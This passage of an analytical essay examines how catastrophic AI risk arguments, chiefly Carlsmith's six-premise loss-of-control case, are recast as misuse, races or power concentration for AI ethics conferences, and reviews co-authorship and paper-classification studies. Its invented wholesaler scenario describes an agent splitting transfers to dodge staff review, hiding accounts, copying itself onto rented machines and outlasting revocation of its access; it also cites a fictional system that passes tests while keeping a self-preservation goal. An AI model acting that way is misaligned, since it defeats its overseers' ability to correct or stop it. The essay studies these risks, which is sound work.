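# Recasting catastrophic AI risk as misuse, race dynamics or power concentration for ethics venues

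## Loss of control and how it gets restated

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers fear loss of control, a situation in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. This fear is most common in AI safety research, which centres on the behaviour and control of capable systems. AI ethics research overlaps with safety research but centres on fairness, accountability and harm to people now. AI ethics has two main conferences: AIES (short for "AI, Ethics, and Society") and FAccT (short for "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency").

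Authors writing about AI catastrophe for ethics conferences, which have their own norms about evidence and subject matter, often attribute the danger to a malicious user, a race between developers, a badly arranged society, or a few people with too much power. Recasting means presenting a concern about loss of control as one of these other problems. What is at stake is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger. This includes existential risk, the chance of harm that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

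A threat model is a stated chain of causes by which AI could lead to a particular harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because "threat modeling" implies that somebody is making the threat, and some AI risks involve no such person. Loss of control is one such risk. Fidelity is how much of the original threat model, including its causes and remedies, survives recasting, and judging it requires knowing the original in some detail.

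### The argument in six premises

The standard version of the loss-of-control argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Later writers rely heavily on it. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises.

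Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and their models of the world are good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve. The argument makes six claims about the years up to 2070. The labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026). The probabilities are Carlsmith's, and each assumes that the claims above it are true.

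| Premise | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
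| Disempowerment | Some of this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, the figures give about 5%. Carlsmith considered them uncertain. His low-end and high-end guesses gave results between roughly 1% and 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. For judging a restatement, the numbers matter less than how the argument is divided into premises, because an author can keep some premises and drop the rest.

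Alignment Difficulty is the premise that newcomers most often misread. It compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy. Carlsmith calls a system "aligned" if its objectives do not lead it to behave in ways its designers did not intend. A trading program that misjudges a share price is incompetent but aligned. Misaligned behaviour is competent but aimed at the wrong thing, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing money rather than giving a bad presentation. A house-cleaning robot that killed cats would sell poorly, so systems that behave badly mostly stay in the laboratory. Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well enough to be useful and profitable, and whose faults appear later.

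Not every misaligned system is a danger to the world. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but the harm stays local because the system does not try to acquire more computers or resist the engineers who come to fix it.

### How a system gets the wrong goal

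One route to loss of control is a misspecified goal. Developers reward a system for something measurable that stands in for what they want, and the system can score well without doing what they want. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe a well-known case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than it would have by racing properly.

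Their other example, which will be more familiar to readers from AI ethics, is health-care software that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software gave considerably sicker black patients the same risk scores as white patients, and it identified fewer than half of the black patients who should have had extra care. At FAccT this would count as a finding about discrimination, while Hendrycks and his co-authors put it in their chapter on rogue AIs, as an instance of the same fault that sent the boat in circles. Both readings are fair, and the two research communities share much at this step of the argument. They diverge later, over power-seeking, which the health-care software does not show.

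The other route is a goal that generalises wrongly, which can happen even when developers measure exactly the right thing. Training selects systems that score well, and a system can score well while pursuing something that merely accompanied success in the training environment. Carlsmith's illustration is a program that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to find exits or to find green arrows, and nobody can tell which until it is run in a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys hoarded keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful.

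### Why so many goals call for power

On this argument, a wrong goal becomes dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Money, computing capacity and influence help with nearly any goal. So does continuing to run, since a system that is switched off achieves nothing, and so does keeping the same goal, since a system with a new goal will stop working towards the old one. These last two make correction a problem, because an operator who wants to retrain a faulty system is an obstacle to achieving its faulty goal.

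Carlsmith cites a small-scale demonstration in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith notes that this evidence is limited because the trainers did nothing to discourage such behaviour.

Thorstad makes the most careful recent objection, separating three claims that other writers tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last supports the six-premise argument, and it is a much stronger claim than the others. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also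 cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith, by contrast, points out that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Both agree that agents have reasons to want power, but they disagree about how much an artificial agent's other values would restrain it when power was easy to get.

Thorstad also doubts that goals will go wrong on the scale required. He asked GPT-4o whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith had already written that he expected capable systems to understand perfectly well what people want, and that the difficulty lies in getting them to pursue it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise observe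 that sociopaths understand morality. But this reply doesn't answer Thorstad's main complaint. Showing that a system could understand human values and ignore them falls far short of showing that it probably will, and the known examples of misgeneralised goals mostly come from very simple systems.

Carlsmith has since admitted, in the second essay of the series that begins with *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, that he had left instrumental convergence too vague. A system with some incentive to seek power must also plan and stick to its plans, care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful, and find that its best rogue option beats its best honest one, after accounting for the chance of failure and the unpleasantness of the route. He expects ordinary commercial development to produce systems that plan and care about results in roughly this way. He thinks it is much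 less clear whether going rogue would then be the better option, except where a system could take over the world easily and by many different methods, as much of the older literature assumed.

So Power-Seeking is a contested premise, and a researcher who rejects it has a perfectly good reason to write about some other danger.

### An agent in charge of the accounts

A short invented case will serve for comparison from here on.

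Suppose a wholesale firm tells an AI agent to build up the firm's cash reserves over five years, and lets it pay suppliers, borrow, move cash and open accounts. Staff review any transfer above a certain size. Reviews cause delays, so plans that avoid them score better, and the agent begins to split large transfers into small ones. It opens accounts at other banks. It also rents computing capacity outside the firm and runs copies of itself there, so that an outage will not interrupt the work. The quarterly reports look excellent, but in the third year the finance director finds money in accounts she has never heard of and revokes the agent's access. By then the payroll and loans run through accounts that only the agent can operate, and its copies are still running on the rented machines, so the revocation has no effect. Everyone at the firm meant well, and no competitor was pressing it to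 hurry.

This scenario has the same elements as the six premises. The agent's goal is misspecified because the cash balance is only a stand-in for the health of the business, and the agent gathers resources and escapes correction because both help the balance grow. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that, until research shows otherwise, AI systems should refuse open-ended requests of this kind, such as making as much money as possible.

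Carlsmith counts an AI as rogue only when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, and excludes power that people hand over voluntarily. On that definition, the firm began to lose control with the split transfers, not when it handed over its finances. The authority it had already granted made the rest much easier, though. Carlsmith allows for a spectrum of cases, from a system that breaks out of a locked-down laboratory to one that turns on a society that has already put it in charge of nearly everything.

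The ruin of one wholesaler is also a very small disaster. The story illustrates the mechanism behind Power-Seeking, but the damage is far below the trillion dollars that Carlsmith's premise specifies, and the story does not support Disempowerment. A catastrophe would require a far more capable agent or many firms making the same mistake.

### The other names for the danger

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Race dynamics are competition that rewards developers or states for moving faster with less care. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe distinguish structural risk from accidents and misuse. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Power concentration means a few people, firms or states using AI to gain lasting control over others. Some papers instead use the term "growing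 agency" for the spread of agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little instruction or human intervention.

Some of these are closer to the original argument than others. Competition is already part of it. Carlsmith names it among the main reasons someone might deploy an unsafe system, since a developer may cut testing short to keep a lead, which pushes the others to do the same. He adds that drug companies also compete to be first, and this has not led to a race to the bottom on safety. Agency is part of the argument too, since the premises concern systems that plan. AI that empowers the wrong people is not part of it, and Carlsmith excludes such cases from his estimate in a footnote. A paper about a tyrant with obedient machines therefore describes a different catastrophe from his, even if the headline is similar.

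Safety researchers use these categories in their own work and did not invent them as a disguise for outsiders. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, all then at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, sort catastrophic risks by cause under four headings: malicious use (intentional), AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). The last heading covers only loss of control in the strict sense. Concentration of power comes under malicious use, as harm done by those in power. The three researchers treat all four as dangers in their own right, with separate remedies, and then describe how one can worsen another. For example, a corporate race can shorten the time for safety work, and a careless laboratory can mistake progress in capability for progress in safety, resulting in a powerful system that nobody can control.

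Other overviews divide the field differently. Chin reviewed a number of them, found categories such as misuse, malfunctions, misalignment, mistakes and systemic risk, and judged the sorting fairly subjective. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that the term should cover any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and private concentrations of power. They concede that safety researchers often treat such topics as marginal, which is part of why people suspect recasting at all. But misuse and races are standard topics in the field's own surveys, so a safety researcher's choice to write about them is not by itself a sign of recasting.

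### Substitution, embedding and sincere disagreement

Three different things can be going on when a paper about AI catastrophe puts some other cause in the foreground.

Substitution removes loss of control altogether. A paper might retell the wholesaler's story with a crooked treasurer who orders the agent to hide money abroad. The agent obeys him throughout, so a reader who knew only this version would not learn that an agent might hide money without being told to.

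Embedding keeps loss of control as one item among others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, does this, although it was written for a wide audience and not for an ethics conference. It gives rogue AIs a full chapter with its own research agenda, but a single clause in a long list of harms would also count as embedding.

Some writers who emphasize another cause of AI risk sincerely think it matters more than loss of control. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) writes that he believes artificial superintelligence could destroy humanity, but that the fundamental danger is the power it would confer and the easier access it would give to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. He thinks the focus on rogue systems has done damage, because people who find them implausible then dismiss existential risk altogether.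 Carlsmith reports a milder dispute with the researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that work should concentrate on settings with many human stakeholders and many AI systems. Carlsmith replies that he would feel substantially better if people could get even one system to do what its designers intend.

Someone with Nielsen's views and someone who privately worries about rogue agents could write the same paper, word for word, so readers can seldom tell a writer's motive from the text. Mixed motives are probably common. Hendrycks and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. They recommend attention to a broad range of risks partly because the risks are causally connected and partly because society is increasingly willing to deal with them. The second reason is at least partly about the audience rather than the risks, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight each reason carried. Co-authors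 may also disagree with each other or change their minds between papers.

Substitution and embedding describe texts, so anyone can check for them by reading. Claiming that an author recast a concern also requires a statement from the author or an earlier version of the same argument that still includes loss of control. Without such evidence, it is safer to assume that people who write about race dynamics are worried about them.

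### The removal test

The removal test is a device for comparing restatements with the original, and none of the authors above uses it. Imagine the named cause gone, and ask whether loss of control could still happen. Two further questions go with it, so that every restatement faces the same three:

1. Which of the six premises survive?
2. Does the danger remain once the named cause is gone?
3. Would the proposed remedy address loss of control?

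Suppose a paper recast the wholesaler's troubles as organizational risk and blamed them on poor safety culture: no risk officer, no audits, and junior staff who kept their doubts to themselves. This version keeps Possibility and Incentives. It keeps part of Alignment Difficulty, because the firm still deploys something that only looks safe, but it leaves out the technical reasons why safe systems are hard to build. It also loses Power-Seeking if the paper treats the hidden accounts as a malfunction.

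Good management makes loss of control less likely, but even a firm with an excellent safety culture could lose control of a system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar case in a fictional story, in which a company runs a large battery of tests on a new system and retrains it until it passes. The system has learned to pass tests while keeping a goal of self-preservation, and it acts on that goal once shutting it down has become too costly. The story isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that the original threat model doesn't require negligence.

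The remedies are somewhat more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendations include internal audits and outside "red teams", who attack a system to find its faults. An auditor might well notice the split transfers in the first year, when revoking the agent's access would still have worked. Neither measure would change what the agent is trying to do, and a more capable agent would be better at hiding its aims.

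A yes to the second question means little, because loss of control would remain conceivable after removing almost any single cause. The size of the reduction in danger matters more, and it will differ greatly between a crooked treasurer and a competitive market. A poor score also doesn't mean the paper is wrong. An article on AI-assisted bioterrorism may keep none of Carlsmith's reasoning about goals and still be right about bioterrorism.

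## What AI ethics conferences publish about catastrophe

Recasting makes most sense if ethics conferences would reject the original argument, so the case for it depends largely on what AIES and FAccT ask for. Both have met since 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs AIES jointly with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). FAccT is an ACM conference that grew out of workshops on fairness in machine learning, which *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces back to 2014. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer et al., 2022) describes this area of research as developing amid worries about the growing use of AI where it has serious social consequences.

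Sponsors help pay for both AIES and FAccT. AIES tells prospective donors in *Sponsorship Opportunities* that their money keeps registration fees low and funds student scholarships. Corporate money is contentious at FAccT. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) called for fuller disclosure of researchers' interests, on the model of medical research, in a paper at the conference. In the summer of 2025, Dudy and colleagues ran an online poll in which 128 people voted on statements about FAccT. Voters were divided over how much industry funding was appropriate, although 72% opposed cutting sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees. The poll drew only a small, self-selected part of the community. Still, the unease matters for papers on catastrophe, because many ethics researchers suspect that talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests.

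### Two calls for papers

On paper, AIES is the more open of the two to work on loss of control. Its 2026 call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" among its topics. (Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.) The organisers also mention concentrated control over AI in their opening paragraphs. They "especially encourage" work grounded in real deployments and institutions, but they do not exclude work for being speculative. At its first meeting, AIES gave a prize to a paper on AI races.

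FAccT has recently drawn a firmer line. The FAccT call for 2024 had no rule against speculative work and did not mention AI safety. In October 2024, the 2025 programme chairs announced in a FAccT blog post (2024) that their main goal was a broadly inclusive "big tent". Their FAccT 2025 call listed "technical approaches to AI safety", threat models and value alignment as topics of interest, but excluded work without deep engagement with the social side of computing and work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". The FAccT 2026 call changed "technical approaches" to "sociotechnical approaches", and the chairs for FAccT 2027 have kept both that wording and the scope restriction.

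How much the restriction excludes depends on what "purely" means, and the chairs do not define it. An experiment showing that a current model resists correction would presumably pass, and the chairs also welcome "foresight studies" in the same calls, which are about the future by definition. A philosophical argument about systems that do not yet exist is more likely to be excluded. Authors can't tell in advance where a reviewer will draw the line, which gives them a reason to start from something that has already happened.

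Competition for places is also stiff. FAccT (2026) reports that its 2026 meeting accepted 325 of 985 submissions (33%). Of the accepted papers, 115 were mainly about evaluating systems and 78 about people's experiences with them. Only 30 had "normative foundations and implications" as their main area, which is where an argument like Carlsmith's would most likely fit.

### Four norms

FAccT's formal criteria in 2024 were relevance, quality and potential for impact, which nearly any conference could use. The norms that matter more for work on catastrophe appear in the topics the organisers choose and in what ethics researchers write.

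AI ethics conferences prefer work on documented harm. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), an AIES paper, is typical. It presents a taxonomy of harms that other researchers have already identified, from those that affect individuals to those that affect whole societies. A safety researcher could contribute to such a taxonomy, but would need documented cases.

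Ethics researchers also want to know who gets hurt. AIES asks for marginalized, Indigenous and Global South perspectives, and FAccT's 2024 organisers especially welcomed work grounded in regions that the conference had neglected. Both invite authors to include a statement on how their background shaped the research. Extinction would kill everyone, so it has no particular group of victims. Some critics think this is why extinction appeals as a concern to powerful people, who may escape AI's other harms.

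A third norm is that people are responsible for what machines do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Distributed AI Research Institute published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after a well-known FAccT paper on the dangers of large language models. The statement ​said that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". People who hold this norm therefore resist a sentence whose subject is a rogue AI before they have considered the evidence, because it seems to excuse the company.

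The last norm is suspicion of anyone who presents technology as inevitable. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, argues that AI systems are "not magical or inevitable" and result from people's decisions. Both conferences now list resistance to and refusal of AI as topics. From this point of view, an author who opens by assuming that somebody will build superintelligence soon has already conceded the most important question.

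Carlsmith's argument conflicts with all four norms, though less than a summary might suggest. His figures for Possibility and Incentives give only a 52% chance that both hold, which is far from inevitable. He also blames people, since developers choose to deploy systems they do not understand. The more basic conflict is over what a paper should explain. If the story of the wholesaler's agent were submitted to FAccT, reviewers would probably ask which staff went unpaid, and who approved a five-year instruction with so little supervision. Those are fair questions, and a paper that answered them might be good, but it could do so without explaining why the agent hid the money.

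### What 3,555 papers contain

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, revised later that year) provides the fullest evidence on what the AI ethics and AI safety communities publish. It covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES (833) and FAccT (942). No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 prominent laboratories and researchers, including preprints.

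The ethics half consists of conference papers, regardless of who wrote them, so a safety researcher's paper on race dynamics at AIES would count as ethics. The safety half includes preprints, which authors can word as they please. Differences between the halves may therefore reflect what reviewers reward as well as what researchers believe.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how far the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and integration is how far it combines the concerns of both. They split each scale into low (1 or 2) and high (3 or 4), which gives four modes. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not find.

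| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores do not measure intent. A paper on bias in credit scoring has little reason to discuss rogue AI, and it gets the same low score whether its authors reject the subject or have never thought about it. The figure shows that most research in either field does not engage with the other, which is also true of many neighbouring fields.

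Ethics papers reject AI safety outright over four times as often as safety papers reject AI ethics (1.48% against 0.34%). The difference is statistically significant, although the counts are 26 papers and 6. Safety papers mention the other field more often (40%, compared with 25% of ethics papers), but most mentions are brief. Among the papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers are confrontational. An author who brings loss of control to AIES or FAccT is therefore far more likely to find the subject ignored than to meet hostility in print.

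A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of them: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are a better measure of independent agreement because the researchers had not yet read the model's reasons.

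More than 3,200 of the papers that the model classified as disengaged were not checked by a human. If the model misclassified 3% of them, about a hundred papers would move to the rarer modes, and disengagement would still be over 92%. An error of that size would not change the main finding, but it could change comparisons between small groups, so the difference between 26 and 6 is weak evidence.

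Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted words in titles and abstracts and found that words for catastrophic risk were "(almost) exclusive" to the safety papers. One exception is a 2022 AIES paper with "existential risk" in its title. The counts show only that papers at ethics conferences seldom name catastrophe there, and an author who had recast catastrophic risk as another problem would be least likely to mention it in those places.

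A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the full text of the 163 papers in the rarer modes and grouped their contents into 15 themes. It found discussion of catastrophe and how to frame it in 44% of the bridging papers and 44% of the confrontational ones. No theme differed significantly in frequency between ethics and safety papers. Nobody checked these labels against an independent reading, so they are suggestive at best. But they fit the idea that ethics researchers who take up safety research do discuss catastrophe, often to dispute how safety researchers describe it.

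The study also shows that malicious use is a growing subject in both fields. Roughly two dozen of the 163 papers discuss racing between developers, and their authors largely agree that competition undermines precautions. The fields meet most directly on value alignment, meaning whose values a system should follow and how to make it follow them. Robustness to attack is almost entirely a one-sided interest, covered by 20% of the disengaged papers and none of the bridging ones. Because misuse and races are already common ground, a writer would naturally begin there whether they were looking for an ethics audience or simply cared about those subjects.

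### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship instead of content. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including AIES and FAccT, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one list, either safety or ethics, which gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

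Of the collaborations studied, 83.1% stayed within one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within a camp to 90.7%, so contact between the camps depends heavily on a few people.

The camps are less separate than this suggests. By the same keyword method, 51% of the authors on the map had mixed records. "Safety" also covers much work on robustness and security that has no connection to catastrophe. Co-authorship data don't show what people read or how they review, but they do suggest that few safety researchers have a colleague who can warn them how a paper will strike an ethics reviewer. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the conflict between the two groups, describes what can happen without such advice. Safety researchers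 went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. The questioners may have thought this was normal conversation, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated and came away distrustful.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields about research with human participants and interviewed 17 of them. That subject bears only indirectly on publishing about catastrophe, but one part of the survey asked respondents to rate four risks, including human extinction. They saw extinction as less imminent than biased decisions but put both in the higher-risk group, and researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about severity. The study recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, and people willing to attend it are probably more inclined to agree on this than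 the average AIES or FAccT reviewer.

The interviews include something close to recasting in the opposite direction. A doctoral student with social interests and a technically minded adviser described a plan to "shoehorn in" the important questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. A technical researcher suggested that studies of human-computer interaction would appeal more to safety researchers with different wording and a different stated motivation. Two interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show that people worried about extinction aren't the only ones who adapt how they present a topic to suit their audience.

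### The charge of distraction

Ethics researchers have two main objections to talk of AI catastrophe. One, which would apply even if the danger were real, is that such talk takes limited research money, public attention and lawmakers' time away from harms that are already happening, mostly to people with little power. An essay in Scientific American gives wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by automated management as examples, and calls these the real threat from AI. Janet Haven of Data & Society made the case to US senators, telling them that there was clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people but no equivalent evidence for AI's existential threat. She granted that doomsday was a possible risk, but thought policy should deal with the urgent problems first.

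Many critics add that the distraction benefits AI companies. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, discussion of extinction makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and can shape regulation in their favour. Academics who sincerely worry about extinction may serve those interests without meaning to.

People on the safety side usually reply that there is no need to choose between present harms and catastrophe. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that the danger of catastrophe is no reason to stop discussing present harm. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* cites them for the point that both groups want to address the same root causes, including competitive pressure and weak accountability. There is some evidence that the two groups can act together. In 2023, FAccT's executive committee and over 250 members of its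 community signed a statement asking governments to act on existing research about AI's harms. The signers included Timnit Gebru, an author of "Stochastic Parrots", and safety researchers such as Andrew Critch and David Krueger. VentureBeat reported that another signer, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, quoted a policy group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

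Some safety researchers answer more bluntly that working only on present harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. That persuades only people who already believe a catastrophe is a real prospect. According to the essay on binary thinking, arguably the main difference between the groups is that safety researchers think uncontrollable agents will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Anyone who thinks the chance is negligible will see almost any time spent on the subject as wasted.

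Experimenters have since tested whether attention to one danger reduces the public's attention to another. The trade-off is clearer at a conference, because the programme has a limited number of places. But the objection concerns priorities and doesn't bear on whether Carlsmith's premises are true. It also applies much less to a paper about misuse or concentrated power, which can discuss present victims and future catastrophe together.

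### The charge that the systems don't work

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst made the other main objection at FAccT in 2022, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that people discussing AI ethics and policy usually assume a system does what its makers claim, when many deployed systems do not. Some are given impossible tasks. Others are badly engineered, break down in use, or never had the abilities advertised. On this view, people who fear a machine too competent to stop are accepting vendors' claims about what it can do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the paper as an example of radical confrontation because it rejects the premise behind the worry about loss of control.

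Safety researchers reply that they are talking about far more capable future systems, and that a faulty product from 2022 is weak evidence about those systems. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, they also complain that critics dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without asking whether such models could become the basis of autonomous agents.

Events have since supported this reply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read and grade over 3,500 academic papers, which no system on the market could do when Raji and her co-authors were writing. But initial agreement with the model's scores was low, which shows that a system can complete a task fluently while experts dispute many of the results. The advice to check whether a product works before debating its ethics still holds.

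The objection also weakens the loss-of-control argument less than it seems to. It counts against Possibility, Carlsmith's first premise. But companies' long record of selling systems that do not do what buyers think is evidence for part of Alignment Difficulty, which depends on people deploying systems that only look good enough. A firm that did not notice that its software failed at its task may also miss signs that it is doing something else. Raji and her co-authors were not writing in support of Carlsmith, and a malfunctioning product is very different from one that seeks power. Even so, a safety researcher could cite their evidence at FAccT without disguising the argument it supports.

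### The missing rejections

Published proceedings do not show which submissions reviewers rejected. FAccT's 2024 organisers promised to keep submissions confidential and to release titles, names and abstracts only for accepted papers. For 2026, the programme chairs published totals, which imply that 660 submissions were not accepted. The chairs rejected 52 of these without review for faults such as excessive length or missing anonymization, and did not break down the rest by topic.

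A shortage of papers on loss of control could therefore have several explanations. Safety researchers may have submitted few, preferring to post preprints or publish at technical conferences. Reviewers may have rejected many, fairly or not. Or authors may have guessed what reviewers wanted and changed the subject before submitting. The proceedings would look the same in each case, so telling these explanations apart would require submission records or authors willing to share their earlier drafts and rejection letters.

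## Misuse: blaming the person who uses the system

Misuse requires a person who wants the harm and an AI system that helps by doing roughly what that person asks. If the wholesaler's treasurer orders the agent to hide money abroad and it obeys, he has misused it. If the agent misreads an exchange rate and pays a supplier twice, the firm has had an accident, because nobody wanted the loss and the agent was trying to do its job. In the original story, the agent hides money without being told to, so it is acting on its own.

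Negligence overlaps with these categories because it describes how people behaved, not what the system was doing. A firm that never checks its agent's records is negligent whether the agent is making arithmetic mistakes or building up secret reserves. A negligent firm can therefore suffer an accident or lose control of its agent, but misuse requires intent.

Some writers use "misuse" much more loosely. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, applies it to any existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than autonomous systems, including wars, totalitarian states and slow social decay. In one scenario, people become addicted to virtual companions until society breaks down, although the companies selling the companions wanted only their customers' attention. Used this broadly, the word covers almost every AI catastrophe except a takeover by AI, and it no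 longer identifies a cause.

Misuse in the strict sense suits an ethics conference well. When someone makes deepfake pornography of a colleague, a paper can start from a culprit, a victim and existing harassment law, and reviewers need not accept any forecast about future systems. But the fit is imperfect, because ethics researchers want companies to answer for what they release, and a company can blame a malicious customer instead. Papers on misuse can avoid this problem by covering what developers and researchers should have done to prevent the misuse.

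### The 2018 report

The best-known early treatment of misuse is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. For example, a criminal who sends deceptive emails tailored to each victim must research every one of them, which limits the number of victims. Software that does the research removes that limit. The report also covers weaponised consumer drones, mass surveillance and automated propaganda.

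Brundage and colleagues consider only cases in which someone sets out to undermine another's security, using technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They explicitly exclude competitive "races to the bottom" on safety, which they call real and urgent, and they describe AI safety as a neighbouring field concerned with unintended harm. Because they tell readers that other dangers exist and where to find work on them, it is hard to believe that misuse was a disguise.

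They did, however, suggest research on whether "dual-use", meaning that the same technology can serve good and bad ends, might be a more productive narrative about AI than the "robot apocalypse". They only raised this as a question, and they were just as critical of the story in which automation brings nothing but prosperity. Still, a group that included safety researchers was openly considering in 2018 which account of AI would work best.

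In the conclusion of "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", Brundage and colleagues briefly mention accidents involving highly capable systems, then return to misuse. They warn that future systems may have a "just add your own goals" property, so that anyone who hacks or builds one could direct it as they please. By contrast, Carlsmith's Alignment Difficulty premise is that it is hard to give a capable system the goals one wants.

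The proposed remedies mostly concern access. Researchers might assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, or share some results only with trusted organisations. Companies might let customers use a system without revealing its technical details. Brundage and colleagues also warned against citing misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive is commercial, a concern many ethics researchers would share.

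### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

Allan Dafoe, one of the 26, took up openness at AIES two years later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse the technology or to help others guard against misuse.

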